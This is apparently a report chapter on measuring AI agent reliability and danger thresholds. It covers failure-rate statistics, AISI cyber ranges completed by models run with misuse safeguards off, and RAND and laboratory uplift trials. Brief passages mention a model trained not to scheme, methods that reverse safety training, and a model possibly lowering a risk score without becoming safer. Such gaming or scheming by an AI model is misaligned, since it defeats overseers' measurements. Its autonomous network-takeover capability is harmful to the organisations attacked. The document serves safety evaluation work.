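An agent must be much more than 99% reliable to have a good chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. An agent that fails once in 200 trials on average meets the 99% standard but passes this test only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 passes 74% of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that an agent falls short of 99%.

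The number of tests needed grows quickly for repetitive work. If an agent handles a clerk's 200 daily payments and must get them all right on 99% of days, it can fail on only about one payment in 20,000. Showing this takes roughly 60,000 payments without an error, or 299 days' worth.

Developers sometimes report zero observed failures as a failure rate of zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, showed no instance of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930. In the paper's own example, a small model sometimes wrote code whose running time could leak a password. Two thousand runs before safety training and 2,000 after it would typically contain no failures, so they could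 not show whether the training had helped. Showing that it had helped took a few hundred thousand runs.

### More tasks or more runs

The rule assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task are far from independent. Suppose an agent always fails 2% of tasks and always completes the rest. If a tester runs 50 tasks six times each, there is a 36% chance that the 50 include no tasks the agent fails, in which case all 300 runs succeed. With 300 different tasks, the chance that all 300 runs succeed falls to 0.2%.

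For an agent this consistent, the 50 tasks count as only 50 trials no matter how often the tester repeats them, so the upper bound on its failure rate stays at 5.8%. Real agents are partly erratic, so repeats add some information. Repeats are also the right test if the agent will do the same task many times, which is the case pass^k describes. But to learn how an agent will do on new tasks, it is usually better to use the extra runs on different tasks.

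METR gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original time-horizon paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That is almost exactly the rule-of-three figure and more than the 228 tasks in METR's whole collection. Kwa stresses diversity because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task that the agent fails in real use.

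### When the test itself is broken

Kwa adds that a test can measure 99% reliability only if far fewer than 1% of its tasks have faulty labels, meaning that the test marks correct work as wrong or requires something impossible. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a flawless agent that attempts 300 tasks will fail about six and score 98%. The upper bound on its failure rate will be 3.9%, so the tester will conclude that it has not shown 99% reliability on tasks of any length. Its measured 99% horizon will be zero, as will every other model's.

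A larger sample makes this problem worse. With 3,000 tasks, the flawless agent fails about 60, and the tester would be confident, wrongly, that its success rate is below 99%. A flawless agent has at least a 50% chance of passing 299 tasks without a failure only if no more than about one task in 430 is broken. For a 95% chance, the limit is about one in 5,800.

Examining six failures by hand takes little time and should reveal most of the broken tasks. The reviewers need to have no stake in the result, because it is tempting to blame the task for any failure. They also need to examine some of the successes, because the grader may have missed failures. If a grader catches only half of the real failures, 299 clean verdicts show a failure rate below 2%, not below 1%. The AI judge's known errors on CoworkerBench were all missed failures.

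### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced a much harder version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers would wait over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

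Testing still takes too long if engineers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. When Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs, finding the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Building three versions of a program and letting them vote doesn't solve the problem either, because it is hard to test whether the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Chen's language models also failed together more often than independent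 models would.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

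After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore a 50% chance of another thousand without failure, and a 10% chance of another nine thousand. Strong prior evidence could justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it is usually available. If a developer's last five products all met a requirement, their formula gives the next one about an 86% chance of meeting it. Even this figure holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

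These results come from counting failures without examining how the system works, so the same arithmetic applies to AI agents. But testing can usually show whether an agent is reliable enough for office work, because few office tasks need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The best model on CoworkerBench failed about a third of its simulated workdays, and a few dozen trials are enough to measure a rate that high.

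Agents are also easier to test than flight controls in that they receive fewer inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs a million years of testing, while a system with one input per month needs 16 days. An agent that makes a few hundred payments a day is closer to the slow system, and a developer can run thousands of simulated payments at once. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to test per input and that someone must also check the answers. For agents, the checking often costs more. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

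In other respects, agents are harder to test than flight software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a test predicts reliability only if its cases are statistically representative of real use, and that the same software can be reliable for one user but not another. A flight computer receives a limited set of signals, whereas people can ask an agent for almost anything. They add that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so the only way to trust a repaired program is to run it for a long time again. Replacing the model behind an agent changes much more than one line of code, so strictly speaking the count of trials without a failure should restart from zero.

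### Testing the steps separately

It seems natural to save effort by testing each step on its own and multiplying the results. Suppose a chain has $k$ steps with accuracies $p_1$ to $p_k$, and each step passes $n$ separate tests without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is

$$p_1^n \times p_2^n \times \cdots \times p_k^n = F^n,$$

where $F$ is the full-completion rate. This is also the chance of $n$ complete runs without a failure, so the two tests give the same upper bound. To show 99% reliability on a 32-step chain, a tester needs 299 clean tests of every step, or 9,568 in all, the same number of steps as in 299 full runs.

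Testers have to reduce the work in other ways. They can start each test from a saved copy made just before the payment, which skips hours of preparation, or reuse the results for a step that occurs in many different tasks. If other evidence shows that most steps are safe, they can run nearly all their tests on the risky one.

Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid only if each step is as reliable inside the task as it is alone. In Zhao's chains of calculations, steps were less reliable inside the chain, so results from short chains greatly overstated success on long ones. The list of steps must also be complete. Littlewood and Strigini warn that models built from a system's design leave out errors such as steps in the wrong order or requirements that nobody wrote down. An agent could pass every test of writing emails and still offer an advertiser a slot before the sales manager has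 agreed.

### Making failures more common

Testers can also search for failures, for example by looking for prompts that make a model misbehave. One confirmed failure proves that failure is possible, while thousands of ordinary trials may not produce one. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A search on its own therefore doesn't give a failure rate.

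Testers can still estimate the normal failure rate if they know how much more common the search has made each failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and reweights them so that a harmful answer the unsafe version gives 100 times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of a failure. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

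Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of a model's safety training until failures are frequent enough to count. Training changed the probability of each possible next token, and their method shifts those probabilities back, past those of the untrained model. They then assume that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line and extend the line back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Each batch needed only 1,024 graded runs.

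The method is less dependable when a task can fail in several ways. On one programming task, reweighting gave about a seventy-fifth of the true failure rate because the altered model almost never wrote the programs that caused the real failures. The straight-line estimate was much closer on that task, but on another it was an eighth of the true rate. The method also needs access to token probabilities before and after training. All the tests used short pieces of code from a model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that the method works for an agent that takes a hundred actions.

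*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of likelier stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. The stages are based on how close the model is internally to the failure, so they don't correspond to steps in a task. In tests on very small models, searching for inputs that cause the rarest events often found none, which gave an estimate of zero. An older method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

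### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They first measure, for each test query, the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful answer. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small $p$. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. If the points lie on a straight line, extending it predicts the worst query in a much larger set.

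For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In natural logarithms, the tenfold increase in queries cuts $-\log p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The predicted chance is therefore about one in 460 for the worst in 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000, even if nobody has seen a failure.

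In tests on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, 86% of misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of queries tested, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states explicitly that the forecast depends on two assumptions. The line must stay straight far beyond the data, and the test must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in use. If one prompt in a hundred million breaks a model in a new way, a million test prompts will probably contain none like it, so the forecast won't account for that kind of failure.

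Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. This was a severe test, since they fitted the line to sets of only 44 prompts and reported the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst. When they fitted 5,000 prompts, the forecast was on average too high for four of five measures, though some of these, such as the length of the reply, have little to do with harm. Because the forecast can be too low or too high, adding a fixed margin can't correct it.

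They propose training models so that their worst cases become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because a model may lower its score without becoming safer.

To forecast an agent's failures on long tasks in this way, a tester would need a score for how close each successful run came to failing. A record of passes and failures doesn't include such a score. Six runs per task are also too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000.

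### Reporting a small test

An evaluation that can't afford 299 tasks can still report what its sample supports. The bounds below are at 95% confidence and apply to new tasks of the same kind:

| Result | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 tasks, no failures | 5.8% |
| 50 tasks, six runs each, no failures | 5.8% if the agent is fully consistent on each task, 1% if its runs are independent |
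| 300 tasks, no failures | 1.0% |
| 300 tasks, six failures | 3.9% |
| 300 tasks, six failures, all due to broken tasks that reviewers then removed | 1.0% |

A test report should give the number of different tasks alongside the number of runs, because readers need it to work out the bound. It should also include the source of the tasks and how many failures and successes a person examined. Any forecast beyond the sample should be separate from the measured rate, with its assumptions stated. A tester with 1,000 scored tasks can check the forecasting method by fitting it to 100 of them and predicting the worst of the other 900, although an accurate prediction there doesn't guarantee an accurate one for a million tasks.

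A company can also collect the missing trials after release if someone checks the work before it takes effect. If employees review each payment an agent proposes and record every error they catch, 3,000 payments without an error would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. These payments would come from the company's own customers, so they would be more representative than payments in any simulated bank. The estimate applies as long as the model, its instructions and the kind of payment stay the same.

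## Cyberattack and laboratory tests run from start to finish

A company can check its agent's real payments before they go out to learn how often the agent gets them wrong. Nobody can do that with cyberattacks or dangerous viruses, so testers have agents attack simulated company networks and have volunteers try the relevant laboratory skills on harmless material. In both fields, testers have scored single steps as well as the whole job.

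### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

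In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, a full-completion rate of 30%, and averaged 22 steps across all ten, for partial credit of 69%. The seven failed runs must have averaged almost 18 steps, a little over half the attack.

The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of the 32 steps, which would earn half marks under partial credit, but it never completed the attack in ten runs. If all the steps were equally hard, an agent that averages 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs, and one that averages 22 steps would finish about 46%. Both models finished less often than that. With only ten runs each, the difference could be due to bad luck or to a few late steps that are much harder than the rest.

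A step can count as complete even if the agent failed at it several times first. Each try uses tokens, so the 30% depends partly on how many tries the token budget allowed. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so AISI expects a larger budget to raise its scores.

A chain that an agent never finishes gives little information about the steps it never reached. AISI's second range (its word for a simulated network), "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it and got stuck in the sections on ordinary computer systems. AISI warns that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

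AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. For a chain of 32 equally hard steps, raising the full completion rate from 30% to 60% requires raising the accuracy of each step from 96.3% to 98.4%. The difference between three successes and six could easily be chance, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

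### Near-perfect scores on single tasks

AISI also gives models self-contained hacking exercises, in which they have to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, compared with 30% on the full attack.

The contrast is sharper in AISI's later results. Its collection of single tasks includes six that would take an expert at least eight hours. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five every time within that budget, and the sixth every time when the limit was removed. But GPT-5.5 failed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, even though it had far more tokens available.

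Length is another possible reason besides chaining. The full attack takes a person 20 hours, and the longest single task takes 12. AISI says its single tasks are too short to determine how sharply these models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

AISI also bases its time horizons for cyber work on these single tasks, using an 80% success rate. In February 2026, it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. The estimate leaves out the ranges because there were only two, too few to fit a curve. AISI hasn't measured whether a model with an 80% horizon of several hours completes 80% of network attacks of that length.

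Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports the same weakness in *CyScenarioBench*, its benchmark of complete attack scenarios. According to the company, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors. An agent that can't connect its steps is less dangerous than its scores on those steps suggest, although Irregular draws the opposite conclusion, that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk.

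### A harder network, solved in every completed run

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but two newer models from the same company, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all of their completed runs.

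| Model | Range | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
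| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its cyber range to hold "for a lot longer". The five hours in that headline can't be typical, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

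Twelve successes in twelve runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. All twelve runs were on the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed on a different one.

Scores on single tasks gave little indication of how far apart these models would be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its simulated network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 100% and 85%. Someone reading these results might have expected Sol to solve Zero Energy at least some of the time.

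The chain formula makes the result less surprising. An AI that gets each step right 94% of the time would complete all 32 steps 14% of the time, and at 85% accuracy per step it would do so less than 1% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's tasks aren't the steps of Zero Energy.

Better problem-solving may have mattered more than making fewer mistakes. Zorz reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, and that AISI had not seen such behaviour on any earlier range. If Sol lacked one ability that the attack required, it would have scored zero however reliably it did everything else.

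The result has many caveats. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the models may have done more than a member of the public could get them to do. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on. One of the usual Windows protections was off, and the software lacked recent security updates.

The full-completion rate was measured with a configuration mistake in place that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as Zorz explains. This made the intended attack easier to finish by removing a step, and the runs don't show how often the models would have completed that step.

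AISI notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could also improve the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's security design, took the result seriously. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organisations that progress in frontier models changes their "risk calculus".

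### What the ranges forgive

The Last Ones and Zero Energy both have strict criteria for success, but an agent can try something conspicuous, fail, and try something else. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off a security alert. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents.

One conspicuous action may end an attack on a company with a security team. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions that could attract attention, and each has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of leading defenders to stop the attack. The agent would avoid being stopped only 5% of the time, yet it could score 100% on a range without defenders. An agent might act more carefully if it knew that somebody was watching, but a range where failed attempts have no consequences can't show whether it would.

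Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders in a test range matters, because evasion, the skill such a range tests least, hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while it reached 100% on the two other kinds of single task. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

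Whether an attack is a zero-failure task also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs to get into one particular company may have a single chance before the defenders react, while someone who will settle for any victim can move on to the next. The relevant score for the second attacker is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds against 30% of weakly defended networks has a 97% chance of breaking into at least one of ten.

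### People attempting whole attacks with AI

RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help people complete a cyberattack (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). AISI commissioned the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

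Participants attempted three complete attack chains, and nearly all failed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Most estimates for completing whole chains were not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that AI made a difference or that it helped novices more.

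AI seemed to help people start more than finish. Among novices, the benefit was largest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI access gave participants some basic skills and the motivation to continue. A test that gave partial credit for early questions would have shown a larger effect than one that counted only complete attacks.

Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Unlike the Zero Energy runs, the trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards.

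A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with frozen programs. People in the original trial had struggled with the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot.

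The models in the later test were newer, and they also carried out the attack themselves instead of advising a person, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. In the original trial, a participant had to carry out every step and could misunderstand the advice, mistype a command or give up. An agent reads each error message and responds to it directly. An older model working as an agent might also have beaten people using chatbots.

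Like AISI's ranges, the retest was limited by its passive targets. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but such tests are much more expensive to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill. They also saw one model use progress that another model had made earlier on the same target. Repeated attacks on a real system may therefore not be independent, because a failed attempt can leave the next one with less to do.

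### Strong answers to written questions

AI models were beating experts on written biology tests before anyone had measured the models' effect on laboratory work at any scale. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Answering such a question means working out what to do about an experiment that has gone wrong, which seems close to the help a beginner would need.

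Models also help novices answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on written questions and computer tasks. It describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, about three and a half times as high. The AI group did much better on most of the tests and matched or beat human experts on some.

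The one exception was a test of long written answers about virology. Novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, a difference small enough to be noise. This result doesn't prove that the advantage disappears on longer work, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain on short questions carries over.

Test questions may also be tidier than real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday lab work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Existing benchmarks built from charts and images in scientific papers may leave these out. The paper introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data.

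### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group anyone was in.

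Five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. To complete the core workflow, a participant had to succeed at three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

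AI access did not raise the rate of full completion, and it made no statistically significant difference to any single task when the researchers counted all participants. Cell culture came closest (*p* = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly, but excluding dropouts can unbalance randomly assigned groups.

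The AI group did make more progress along the way. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of assembling DNA. As in RAND's trial, AI helped people get started and get further but had no clear effect on how many finished, so it would have appeared to help if the tasks were scored by steps but not if they were scored by full completion.

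Neither impression is very secure, because only nine people finished, and rare successes, like rare failures, take large samples to measure. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

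Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is compatible with a slight harm or a considerable benefit. It probably rules out an effect as large as the one on written and computer tasks, though the two studies used different people, tasks and measures.

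In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory, and overestimated the help from AI even more. They predicted that 12% of the internet group would complete the core workflow, about twice the actual rate, and that 27% of the AI group would, about five times the actual rate.

The trial itself tolerated errors. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and staff supplied the equipment and some of the materials. Hong and colleagues say that participants did not combine the steps into a single workflow from start to finish, so an imperfect result in one task could not spoil later ones. The completion rate would probably have been even lower if each task had used the product of the one before.

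### Bad advice or unpractised hands

The usual explanation for results like these is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats the skill needed to carry out complex biological procedures as one of the main barriers that stop novices from making biological threats. If so, a model could answer every written question correctly without helping a beginner much. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the explanation, because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

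Other results from the trial don't fit this explanation well. Experts had expected novices to find cell culture hard because it depends on practice, yet 95 of the 153 participants succeeded at it. Only nine of those 95 completed all three core tasks, so most of them failed at something other than cell culture.

One candidate is the assembly of DNA, which also required the right choice of materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong recommendations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Bad advice from the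 models can explain why the AI group did no better than the internet group, but not why the internet group also did so poorly.

Better advice from newer models could help people a lot if bad advice was holding them back, but it would do little if the problem was their manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that advice has become more accurate since mid-2025, and give an example in which a 2026 model recommends the correct materials and method where a 2025 model got both wrong. Nobody in that comparison did any laboratory work, so it is evidence about only one of the things success requires.

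*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection, since some kinds of misuse would need only basic skills. The trial's cell culture result partly supports this argument. The low completion rate doesn't, but it comes from a demanding sequence of tasks and is weak evidence about simpler ones.

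Participants' use of the models was also far from ideal. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much. A novice may not know which answer to doubt or what to ask next, whereas experts who write test questions already know what matters and include it in the question.

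### Why the gap closed faster in cyber

In both fields, success on parts of a job overstated success on the whole. In cyber, AI agents then closed the gap within months, at least on undefended networks. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and by December two models were finishing a harder range in every completed run. In biology, there appears to be no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites the trial of mid-2025 models when it describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

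Part of the difference comes from how soon mistakes can be found and corrected. A computer usually reports a failed command at once, and the agent can try another within seconds. Cells take days to grow, so a participant who makes a mistake may not discover it until the following week, and eight weeks leave time for only a few attempts. An agent attacking an undefended network has many chances to repair its errors, and its completion rate rises quickly as it gets better at repairing them.

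AISI also tested agents that carried out every step themselves, while Active Site tested people who had to turn advice into action. That difference can greatly affect results, as in RAND's two cyber studies, where the completion rate changed completely when an agent replaced the person. Completion rates in laboratory work may change similarly as automation spreads. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks, and earlier AI systems have planned and carried out physical experiments on their own. Those demonstrations don't show that an agent could complete a long workflow without help.

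Cyberattack tests are also much cheaper to repeat. RAND repeated its challenges for under $20, but repeating the Active Site trial would mean recruiting another 153 people for eight weeks. The laboratory gap may already have narrowed without anyone measuring it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

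A cheaper approach would be to test the hardest steps more often and the whole workflow only occasionally. Aguirre and colleagues recommend this focus on bottlenecks for cyberattacks, where a little extra help on one step could quickly increase the number of complete attacks. Likewise, even if AI had enabled every participant in the laboratory trial to succeed at cell culture, few more would have completed the workflow unless the other two tasks had also become easier.

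## Setting danger thresholds for tasks that must fully succeed

AI developers use results like these to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published policies on this. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the developer says require stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

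Misuse thresholds usually describe a harmful task that someone could complete with the model's help. To test whether a model has reached one, a developer has to decide how often the task must succeed, how many attempts the person gets and how much of the work the person does.

### What the developers wrote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) word their main misuse thresholds as follows:

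| Threshold | Who does the work | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon that could be catastrophic, and in deploying it |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The whole job, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists |
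| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | The model, without human intervention or given only a broad goal | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or a new kind of attack from start to finish |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
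| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

No threshold in the three policies includes a success rate or a number of attempts. The policies give other numbers, such as a baseline year for comparison (2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for one of Anthropic's thresholds). The policies usually describe the people involved, but rarely how much time those people have or which steps they can do unaided.

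Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to including both missing numbers, because expected harm depends on them:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance that each succeeds} \times \text{harm per success}.$$

Google DeepMind does not publish values for any of the three. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that OpenAI's framework also omits the details of its capability tests.

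Some vagueness in a danger threshold is reasonable, because a fixed pass mark on a particular test becomes useless once the test is too easy, as happened to several cyber tests within months. But a developer can leave the test unspecified and still say whether one success in a hundred attempts would cross the threshold.

### One score, two possible mistakes

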